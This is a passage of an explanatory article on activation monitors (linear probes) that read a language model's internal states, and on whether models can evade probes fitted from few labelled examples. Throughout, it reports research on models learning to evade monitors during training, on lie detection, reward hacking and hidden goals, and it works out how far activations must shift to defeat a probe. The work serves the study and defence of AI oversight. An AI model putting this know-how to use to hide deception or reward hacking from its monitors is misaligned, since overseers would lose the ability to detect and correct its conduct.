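# Can a model evade an activation monitor fitted to it from a small sample?

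## What an activation monitor is and what it means to evade one

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model runs. It scores each conversation, or each step of a longer task, for some property, such as a lie by the model or a request for help with a cyberattack. If the score passes a threshold, an alarm goes off, and the operator can block the reply or pass the conversation to a slower, more careful check. Google already runs such monitors on public versions of its Gemini model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

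Activation monitors are attractive because they add only a little arithmetic to what the model already computes to write an answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against misuse, a simple monitor on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate checking model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. But an activation monitor needs labelled examples before it can be used. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, point out that one can ask a language model in plain words to look for violence or harassment, whereas internal states can't be interpreted without such examples. These are often scarce, which raises the question of whether a model can evade a monitor fitted to it from only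 a few.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. An activation is the state of the stream for one token at one layer, a vector *h* with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

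No single number in *h* has a fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that if we rotated the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. Two models that always give the same answers can therefore represent the same information in different directions, and a monitor that works on one can produce noise on the other.

### From an activation to an alarm

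The simplest activation monitor is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it to study image classifiers, and compared it to a thermometer, because it takes a reading without influencing the network. For a single yes-or-no property the formula is

score = sigmoid(*w·h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product *w·h* multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, which measures how far *h* lies along the direction *w*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b*, without changing the language model, so that examples with the property score near 1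 and the others near 0.

Monitors differ in which of a conversation's tokens they take activations from. The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages over all the tokens at one layer in the middle of the model. The simpler probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) use the last token of the reply.

They are also unusually precise about what their probes flag. The probes are meant to detect statements the model believes to be false, not intent to deceive or misleading statements that happen to be true. This limits what counts as evasion. A model that misled its user with carefully chosen true statements would do harm, but it would not be evading this monitor, which was not designed to detect them.

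To turn the score into an alarm, someone has to pick a threshold. Developers usually run the monitor on a set of harmless examples and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them score higher. Shire and Kim (2026) accept 1% in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are allowed to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use.

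Harmless examples are easy to find, but a strict threshold needs many of them, and a sample large enough to fit *w* and *b* can be far too small to set it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless cases will set off the alarm, even with the threshold at the highest score among them. The same formula gives 299 examples for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%.

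### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers mostly grade monitors by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S⁺* > *S⁻*) + ½ Pr(*S⁺* = *S⁻*)

AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It doesn't use an alarm threshold, which limits its value as a guide to practice. To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the tester sets a threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm, then calculates the share of cases the monitor should catch that also raise one.

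A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many true cases at a low false-alarm rate. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, who built probes for high-stakes conversations, report an average AUROC above 0.91, yet at 1% false alarms the probes caught only about 43% of the true cases. In Gao's tests, a monitor that combined activations with the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Another monitor, built to detect AI agents obeying instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% threshold. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases for that test, so the zero is a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate. These gaps arise because AUROC averages over every pair of harmful and harmless examples, most of which are easy to tell apart, while the threshold depends on the few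 harmless examples that score highest.

When harmful conversations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 80 of them and also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to open about 126 alarms, on average, to find one real case.

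Real detectors behave much like this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks in 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten independent checks has a 40% chance of at least one.

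An operator who cannot review 10,000 false alarms will raise the threshold, and the higher the threshold, the less a harmful conversation's score has to drop to fall below it. The monitor in the example also missed 20 harmful conversations from the start. Those misses don't count as evasion, because showing evasion requires comparing what the monitor catches now with what it used to catch.

### Bespoke and cross-model monitors, labelled and unlabelled samples

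A bespoke monitor is one that developers train on labelled activations from the model it watches. For each new model, they have to collect activations, choose a layer, fit the probe and validate it again. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to avoid this work with a cross-model monitor, which they train on other models and then apply to the new one. Their monitor represents each text by its distance to each of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. To set it up for a new model, developers only need to run the anchors through that model once, without labels.

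A labelled sample pairs each activation with the right answer, while an unlabelled sample contains only activations. Unlabelled samples are very easy to collect, since any text will do. How hard labelling is depends on the property. A prompt that asks for malware can be given the same label for every model, but whether an answer is a lie depends on the model that gave it. Hollinsworth and colleagues show this with two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same words need opposite labels.

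Labelling such cases takes either careful questioning of the model or knowledge of how its developers trained it, so labelled samples of these lies are likely to stay small. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead train their probes on falsehoods that they can label from the text alone, because each contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. They then test whether the probes also catch the lies that are harder to label.

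### Four reasons a score can fall

A model evades an activation monitor when it continues the monitored behavior but the monitor's score falls below its alarm threshold. Both conditions need checking, because a low score on a lie detector is correct if the model has stopped lying.

Often the score changes because the developer updated the model for some other purpose, such as teaching it a new task or compressing it. In this case, called representation drift, the activations change while the monitor stays fixed, and nothing in the process rewards a lower score. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed through ordinary updates and made 18 before-and-after comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. Drift can evidently push scores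 in either direction, and a check on AUROC alone can miss it.

Training against the monitor is different because it rewards a lower score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, did this deliberately by adding a toxicity probe's score to the quantity that training minimises. This is meant to make the model less toxic, but it may only shift the activations to where the probe gives a low score, while the replies stay toxic. Wehner and Fritz used a separate classifier to judge the text of the replies, so they could tell the two outcomes apart. The model doesn't need to plan this kind of evasion, because optimisation alone can produce it.

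A model might also alter its activations on request, with no change to its weights. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to lower a monitor's score on a fixed sentence, and none learned to do so.

Finally, a user's input can mislead the monitor. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improved probes do little to stop attackers who adapt to them. Users can also mislead a monitor unintentionally. McKenzie and colleagues found that joking about a serious subject lowers the score.

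A model can evade a monitor only if it has been trained against the monitor or alters its activations on request. Missed cases caused by a bad update are a maintenance failure, and those caused by a misleading prompt are evasion by the user. These problems have different remedies, but an operator who sees only the missed cases cannot tell which one has occurred.

### A lost signal and a signal the monitor no longer reads

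Suppose an update adds the same vector *d* to every activation. The total inside the sigmoid becomes *w·*(*h* + *d*) + *b*, which is the old total plus *w·d*. Because every example's total shifts by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. Shire and Kim could often repair this kind of damage by choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase.

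Now suppose the update rotates the activations, so that the difference between honest and dishonest answers points in a new direction. The old *w* still measures the old direction, so its AUROC can fall towards 0.5. The signal is still in the activations, and a new probe would detect it as well as the old one did before the update.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from neural networks, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. The signal is then lost to linear probes, but a nonlinear probe may still detect it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a small example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after *LEACE*'s method has made every straight boundary no better than a constant guess.

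Researchers refit the monitor on the changed model and see whether it works again. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this in 42 cases after ordinary updates. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the signal had moved rather than disappeared. After training a model against a probe, Wehner and Fritz compare the probe used in training, probes held out from training, and new probes fitted afterwards. If the old probe fails and a new one works, the model has evaded the old probe, but another monitor can still detect the information.

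A refitted probe that works proves that the signal is there. If the probe fails, however, the signal may be lost or the probe may just have had too few examples, and with thirty labelled conversations it is hard to tell which.

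## Three answers to whether a fitted monitor can be evaded

Researchers disagree about what happens when a model changes after a monitor has been fitted to it. Some expect the model to evade the monitor once training rewards low monitor scores. Others expect the monitored property to stay readable, so that a monitor refitted on fresh activations can detect it again. A third group thinks the outcome depends on what changed the model. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

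### The case for expecting evasion

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, proposes a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train on what a model produces but never on the tools for inspecting how it got there, because they rely on those tools to detect misbehavior. Steven Byrnes agrees with this rule for today's language models, even in a post titled *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

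The geometry of linear probes supports the view that a model can evade them. A probe's score depends on the activation *h* only through *w·h*, where *w* is the probe's weight vector. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, the model can move it along any of 4,095 independent directions at right angles to *w* without changing the score. Suppose harmful conversations differ from harmless ones by a step of fixed length in some direction *u*. This step changes the score in proportion to the cosine of the angle between *u* and *w*. If *u* starts out in line with *w* and training turns it by 60 degrees, the step changes the score by half as much. At 90 degrees, it doesn't change the score at all. The model need not lose any ability, provided the layers that use *u* change along with it.

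*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, gives a reason to think training would find this route first. Conduct such as reward hacking, where a model games the tests that grade it, probably depends on machinery spread across the network, which is slow to change, while rotating a single representation is quick.

A small sample makes evasion look even easier. Thirty labelled examples put only thirty conditions on 4,096 weights, so a vast number of probes fit them perfectly, and the one the developer gets may rely on chance features of the sample. Even a good detector can have this fault. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) checked their detector by hand on just one example and concluded that it depended heavily on whether an answer was true, but also to some extent on irrelevant cues. A model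 could evade such a detector by lying without those cues.

Commenters on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, also argue that training on a model's activations leaves a developer with nothing further to check. A developer who trains only on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. In *Neural Chameleons* (2026), McGuinness and colleagues gave a proof of concept for the worst case by showing that models can learn to evade activation monitors they have never encountered.

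### The case for refitting

The thousands of spare directions also help whoever refits the monitor. Let *μ₁* be the average activation in harmful conversations and *μ₀* the average in harmless ones. To stop one probe from telling the two groups apart on average, a model has to satisfy a single equation:

*w·*(*μ₁* − *μ₀*) = 0

*LEACE* proves that the two averages must be equal for a model to defeat every linear probe at that layer. They must match in all 4,096 numbers, and the developer can always try another layer.

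The model also uses the property in its own computation. If it is pursuing a hidden goal, its activations have to represent that goal for later layers to act on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports related evidence that models trained not to say a certain word still carried recoverable information about it. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the training rewarded silence about the word, not a low score on a probe, and a trace in the activations doesn't prove that the model was using it.

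Whether a linear probe can read the information a model uses is a separate question. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear probes to constraints that the architecture places on a model's representations. If that is right, a model can't easily abandon linear encoding. But layers apply nonlinear operations after reading from the residual stream through matrices, so later layers could in principle use information that no linear probe detects.

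The most direct evidence comes from refitting, which worked for Duan after ordinary updates. Wehner and Fritz had similar success with refitting after training a model against toxicity probes, and conclude that developers who can refit have little need for large sets of different probes. They also found that accurate probes fitted on separate samples pointed in quite different directions. People who expect evasion can cite this finding too, since it suggests that any one probe captures only part of the relevant information. But the differences may just reflect noise from fitting so many weights to few examples.

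Nanda guesses that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit a new probe that works afterwards, but says nobody knows yet. Refitting during training worries Nanda more. If the developer replaces the probe every hundred steps and keeps training against the new one, the model is under pressure to become hard to probe at all. One commenter doubts this, because a model that has so far only rotated its representations will probably just rotate them again.

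Refitting has a practical weakness too: for conduct such as lying, the developer may have to find and label new examples after every change.

### The case that it depends on the pressure

Even ordinary updates, which don't reward a lower monitor score, differ in how much they disturb a monitor. Duan found that compressing a model's weights hardly affected its probes, while fine-tuning often disturbed them. Duan suggests this is because compression is meant to preserve the model's behavior, whereas fine-tuning can rotate its internal coordinates.

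The harshest treatment is to put the monitor's score into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In one of their methods Wehner and Fritz use

loss = *L* + *λp*

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts the training text, *p* is the probe's score and *λ* sets how much the score counts. The slope of *p* with respect to the activation is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. So the penalty pushes activations straight back along *w*, the one direction that matters to the probe, whether or not the model's replies get any better.

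Reinforcement learning can use the same score without calculating that slope. The model makes many attempts at a task, the probe scores each one, and training makes the attempts with good scores more likely. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives an example with 32 attempts, of which the probe flags 16 as reward hacking. If the probe was accurate to begin with, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

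I would be easy to accept this too quickly.

Suppose one of the 16 unflagged attempts is a hack that the probe missed. If hacking earns more marks on the task, that attempt gets the highest total reward of all 32, and training will favour it over the 15 honest ones. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models can learn to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, though some other kinds of probe still worked.

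The LessWrong post ranks letting the gradient pass through the probe as the riskiest option, and using the score only as a reward as less risky. It ranks taking the score from a frozen copy of the original model as safer still, and says Goodfire, an interpretability company, does this to reduce hallucinations. The model being trained can then lower the score only by writing something different, not by shifting its own activations. Wehner and Fritz's other method, preference training, has the same protection because they scored replies from the original model before training began. Their probes stayed accurate under this method, although they ran each experiment only once.

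Byrnes favours a design at the safe end of the ranking, in which a system stores its beliefs apart from its desires and the monitor's score updates only the desires. Training then could not directly rewrite the beliefs that the monitor examines. Byrnes concedes that training could still reinforce a deception that arose by chance and went undetected, and according to the LessWrong post, the design would probably be hard to build with language models.

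Whether a model learns to evade a monitor depends on the task as well as the training method. In Nanda's account, training tends to take the easiest route to a better result. The monitor therefore has to be very robust if the model can only do well by breaking it, but if the model could do almost as well honestly, evasion only has to be harder than honesty. This fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that training with a lie detector can produce either honest or evasive models, depending on the set-up.

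Instructions alone did not lower any monitor's score in tests by Baldelli and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether models have any control over their activations, because a model that appears to steer them may only have learned which sentences get which scores.

### The disagreement over shared monitors

Hopes for cross-model monitors rest on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models become more capable, they come to agree about which examples are alike. Bakker and Louizos build on this with their anchors, measuring each distance as an angle. An update that rotates every activation in the same way would break an ordinary probe but not their monitor, because the angles stay the same if the developer also runs the anchors through the updated model. The protection is partial, since adding the same vector to every activation can still change the angles. Even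 so, they found their monitors more stable than standard probes after updates.

The case against sharing monitors is the same as the case against monoculture in computer security. Anyone who finds a weakness in a shared monitor can try the same trick on every model that depends on it, and can practise on whichever model is easiest to obtain. Anchors don't prevent this, because the monitor still reduces hundreds of angles to one score, and an evader only has to lower that score. Shared monitors can also fail together. Bakker and Louizos found that, on one small model, every probe imported from another model did little better than guessing at which answers were true, while a probe trained on that model worked well. The imported probes failed to transfer and were not evaded, but the result suggests that several imported monitors may offer less protection than one would expect from their number.

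The two sides are mostly talking about different dangers. Common structure could protect a monitor against accidental change but still leave it vulnerable to someone searching for a weakness.

### The questions that divide the views

- What does a small sample cost? If it only makes scores noisier, the operator loses some recall but the model gains no particular way out. If it makes the probe depend on accidents of the sample, evasion becomes cheap. The case for refitting has the most to lose here, since it needs new labels after every change.
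- Does change erase the signal or move it? Even if refitting works after ordinary fine-tuning, it may not work after training that rewarded a low score.
- What does training pressure do? A fair test would use the same probe in the loss, as a reward and on a frozen copy, with a separate judge of whether the conduct had stopped.
- Can models control their own activations? If they can, a developer could follow Mowshowitz's rule to the letter and still end up with a model that evades its monitor.
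- Does sharing help? To answer this, researchers need to compare shared and bespoke monitors on the same model, both after routine updates and against a deliberate search for weaknesses.

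## How the size of the sample affects a monitor

When a developer fits a probe from few examples, the weights point partly in the right direction and partly in a random one. A simple model shows how the balance depends on the size of the sample. Suppose an activation has *d* coordinates, and let *y* be +1 for a harmful conversation and −1 for a harmless one. Each activation is then

*h* = *yμ* + *z*

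Activations from harmful conversations are centered on +*μ* and those from harmless ones on −*μ*. The noise *z* around each center is normally distributed with variance 1 in every coordinate, so the length |*μ*| measures how clearly the activations separate the two groups.

The developer has *n* labelled examples and fits the probe by multiplying each activation by its label and averaging:

*w* = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢhᵢ*

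Multiplying by the label flips the harmless activations over, so that all *n* of them scatter around +*μ*. Averaging keeps *μ* and cuts the variance of the noise to 1/*n* per coordinate. With *d* coordinates, the noise left in *w* has a squared length of about *d*/*n*, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it lies almost at right angles to *μ*. By Pythagoras, the length of *w* is about √(|*μ*|² + *d*/*n*), and the cosine of the angle between *w* and the true direction is

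cosine ≈ |*μ*| / √(|*μ*|² + *d*/*n*)

The probe flags a new conversation if *w·h* is above zero. After dividing by the length of *w*, scores in harmful conversations average |*μ*| × cosine and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ(|*μ*| × cosine)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

If |*μ*| = 3 and *d* = 4,096, a probe that pointed exactly along *μ* would be right 99.9% of the time. With 100 examples, *d*/*n* is about 41, the cosine between the fitted probe and *μ* is 0.42, and the accuracy is 90%. With 1,000 examples, the cosine is 0.83 and the accuracy is 99.4%. The gap is wider at a strict threshold. If the developer allows 1% false alarms, the probe fitted on 1,000 examples catches more than 99% of harmful conversations, but the probe fitted on 100 catches only 59%, although its AUROC is 0.96.

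The formula depends on *d* and *n* only through their ratio *d*/*n*, so cutting the number of coordinates helps as much as adding examples. If 300 coordinates kept the whole of *μ*, 100 examples would give a cosine of 0.87 and an accuracy of 99.5%. One way to reduce the number of coordinates is to describe each text by its distances to a few hundred anchors. But the choice of coordinates matters. If *μ* is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, 300 picked at random keep about 27% of its length, and accuracy is 63%, far below what the same 100 examples achieve with every coordinate.

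### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, that zero is the right threshold, and that the probe is fitted by a crude method. It also assumes that every label is correct, though some are ambiguous, and that the examples are independent and resemble the conversations the monitor will later be used on.

The assumption about noise is false for some models. If activations vary much more in some directions than in others, most of the error in a plain average comes from the noisy directions, and a method that gives those directions less weight can classify more accurately with the same examples. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) compared one such method, shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, with simpler classifiers at sorting banking questions, news stories and other short texts from a few labelled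 examples per category. The classifiers used text embeddings, the vectors that a model produces to summarise a text. On embeddings of 4,096 numbers from E5-Mistral, a model built like a chatbot, the method beat both a tuned linear probe and a rule based on class averages in all 16 settings. On two models of a different design, it mostly didn't help. Based on further tests, Qu attributes the difference to the model rather than the number of dimensions, so *d* is only a rough guide to how many examples a probe needs.

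### How far an activation has to move

A small sample also makes the probe easier to evade. Measured along the fitted weights *w*, the typical harmful conversation is |*μ*| × cosine above the threshold. That margin is 3 for a perfect probe but 1.27 for the probe fitted on 100 examples. Anyone who knows *w* can shift the activation in the opposite direction, and a shift of 1.27 brings the typical harmful conversation down to the threshold.

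The small sample doesn't make evasion easier for someone who knows only the true direction. A shift along *μ* lowers the score in proportion to the cosine between *μ* and *w*, but the margin has shrunk by the same factor, so the shift must still have length 3. A shift in a random direction would have to be about 80 long, because its cosine with *w* is typically about 1/64.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a general formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier when an opponent can shift its inputs. In this model, the formula reduces to Φ(|*μ*| × cosine − *s*) for a shift of length *s* against the fitted weights. For a shift of 1, the probe still catches the following share of harmful conversations:

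| Labelled examples | Cosine | No shift | Shift of 1 along the true direction | Shift of 1 against the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 77% | 69% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 90% | 80% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 99.4% | 95% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

A small sample weakens a monitor most when the fitted weights are known. Training a model with the probe's score in the loss automatically uses those weights, but a user who sees only the model's replies can't use them to guide an attempt to evade the monitor.

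Shifting activations against the probe's weights also leaves most of the signal in place. Defeating the probe fitted on 100 examples takes a shift of 1.27, but only 0.54 of that lies along the true direction, and the rest lies in directions that the probe uses by accident. If every harmful activation moved this way, the old probe would miss half of them, but a new probe fitted on unlimited data would still be 99.7% accurate. This is the best case for refitting, if the developer can find enough new labels.

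### When robustness needs more data

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, which can fail when someone makes tiny changes to a picture. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that withstanding such changes can take far more examples than being accurate on unaltered inputs. They used the same two-cluster model and the same averaging probe, but set the clusters far enough apart that a single labelled example gives 99% accuracy. In their units, each coordinate of the true mean is about 1 in size and the noise has a standard deviation of order *d*^(1/4). The opponent may change every coordinate by up to *ε*, which is at most 1/4. The result has two halves:

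- For all but the smallest *ε*, a constant times *ε*²√*d* examples are enough for the averaging probe to keep its error at or below 1% despite the opponent.
- With fewer than another constant times *ε*²√*d*/log *d* examples, no learning method does appreciably better than tossing a coin.

A rough calculation shows where √*d* comes from. When *n* is small, each weight is mostly noise of size *d*^(1/4)/√*n*. The opponent can move every coordinate by *ε* against the sign of its weight, and these *d* small changes together lower the score by about *εd* × *d*^(1/4)/√*n*. The typical score is *d*, so it stays positive only if √*n* exceeds *εd*^(1/4), which means *n* must exceed *ε*²√*d*.

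The theorem describes how the number of extra examples needed grows with *d*, but not how many examples a particular monitor needs. At *d* = 4,096 and the largest allowed shift, *ε*²√*d* is only 4, so whether the increase matters depends on the unstated constants. But the proof needs just one fixed shift for each class, so Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound holds even if the opponent cannot adapt to the particular classifier.

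Later work found that how much an opponent worsens the effect of a small sample depends heavily on the set-up. Dan and colleagues extended the analysis to other kinds of shift and to noise that differs between directions. They found that the error due to limited data is proportional to *d*/*n* with or without an opponent, but that the opponent multiplies it. If the noise is equal in all directions and the shift is shorter than about 1/|*μ*|, the multiplier is at most a constant. For larger shifts it can grow with *d*. The table shows the effect on a small scale. With 1,000 examples instead of unlimited data, the monitor does about 0.5 percentage points worse without a shift and 4.6 points worse with a shift of 1 against the weights.

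*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a straight boundary can separate perfectly, even after an opponent shifts the examples. For some of these problems, with *n* examples in *d* dimensions, the ordinary error falls as 1/*n*, while the robust error of any method is at least of order *d*/*n*. The dependence on *d* disappears if the gap between the classes is comfortably larger than the distance the opponent can shift an example. A small sample may therefore be enough to detect a property safely if the model encodes it very strongly, but may not be enough if the model encodes it faintly.

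A recent theorem seems to contradict all this. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Their method trains many robust classifiers on random halves of the sample and combines their predictions by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reached the same bound slightly earlier for problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists.

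The results are compatible because they concern different problems. Schmidt and colleagues chose a problem that is very easy without an opponent, whereas the new theorem concerns the hardest problem for a given type of classifier, where learning takes many examples even without an opponent. For linear classifiers on 4,096 coordinates, the guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to about 4,096, so it doesn't help a developer who has only a hundred. The method also requires advance knowledge of which shifts the opponent can make.

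In theory, unlabelled activations, which are easier to collect, can make up for a small labelled sample. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) showed that in Schmidt and colleagues' model, a classifier can become robust by labelling extra data itself and training on it, even when the labelled data alone is far too small. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that one labelled example is enough, given sufficient unlabelled ones. The line on which the two clusters lie can be found from the unlabelled points, so the label is needed only to tell which end is which.

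This works because the model contains only the two clusters. Real conversations differ in topic, language and length, and lies may be rare among them, so the most obvious pattern in unlabelled activations will probably be something other than lying.

### One to ten positive examples

Samples of misconduct are usually lopsided as well as small, since a developer may have thousands of honest answers and only a handful of lies. If the probe's weights are the difference between the two group averages, the simple model still applies with *n* replaced by

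effective *n* = 4*n₊n₋*/(*n₊* + *n₋*)

where *n₊* and *n₋* are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Ten lies and ten honest answers give an effective *n* of 20. Ten lies and 1,750 honest answers give 39.8, and no number of honest answers can raise it above 40. Extra negatives are worth having, but they can't do more than double the effective sample.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether extra negatives help in practice. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 harmless emails for training. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, with 340 honest answers. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes, and is then pressured to say something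 else. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at first, so that a wrong answer under pressure was dishonest rather than mistaken.

They trained 13 types of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either all the negatives or only as many negatives as positives, and repeated each run ten times on different random splits. For the five types with the highest AUROC, using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false alarm rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC was zero on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

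The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, which the probes had not seen in training. On these messages, using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. This is worrying for a monitor of rare misconduct, because the next case may look quite unlike the few the developer has.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped the five best types of probe about as much as doubling the real examples, raising recall by 10.4 points. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally fell, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Some of these emails were also very similar to one another. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not in every comparison.

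These results suggest that small samples are more usable than expected from the geometry alone. But spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and nobody in the study tried to evade the probes.

### Harm directions from 100 examples per class

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on 12 small models, three from each of four families: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and a copy of that version altered so that it no longer refuses. Each probe used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for fitting, and another 50 of each for choosing the layer. The test prompts included three collections not used for fitting, one consisting of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

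A probe that used the difference between the two class averages as its direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. The simple model predicts 67% for that AUROC, which is close. A second probe started from the same direction and adjusted it to rank the training examples better. Its AUROC was barely higher, at 0.982, but it caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at the same false alarm rate.

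The simple model is worse at predicting the effect of sample size. Llorente-Saguer repeated the fitting with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 examples per class, and the averaging probe stopped improving at about 50. For activations with 1,024 coordinates, a typical width in this group, the simple model predicts that AUROC would rise from about 0.94 at 50 examples per class to 0.975 at 100. The most likely explanation is that most of the noise lies in far fewer directions than the activations have coordinates, so small samples lower AUROC less than the simple model predicts. The adjusted probe was still improving at 100 examples per class, so some of the averaging probe's remaining error came from the way it was fitted.

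A sample can also have flaws that more examples from the same source won't fix. In this study's raw data, the harmful prompts used for fitting all ended in a full stop, while the harmless ones almost never did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation would have scored an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed the punctuation, but a developer who missed it could have built a monitor that detected full stops instead of harmful content and still scored very well in tests on similar prompts.

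Even a good fit finds only one of multiple directions that can detect harm. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of reducing a prompt's activations to one vector: using the last token, or taking the highest value of each coordinate over all the tokens. The two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, and both detected harm well. Removing the last-token direction barely affected probes that used the highest values. A developer might therefore gain some protection by fitting one probe of each kind, although Llorente-Saguer did not test the probes against attempts to avoid detection.

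Further training can also make the fitted direction outdated. In Gemma-3, instruction training rotated the direction by 73 degrees. A probe fitted on the base model detected 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-trained version, while a probe fitted on that version detected 75.1%.

### Kinds of example

The simple model treats examples as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. For each learning curve, Checkervarty estimated how many examples gave half the total improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions.

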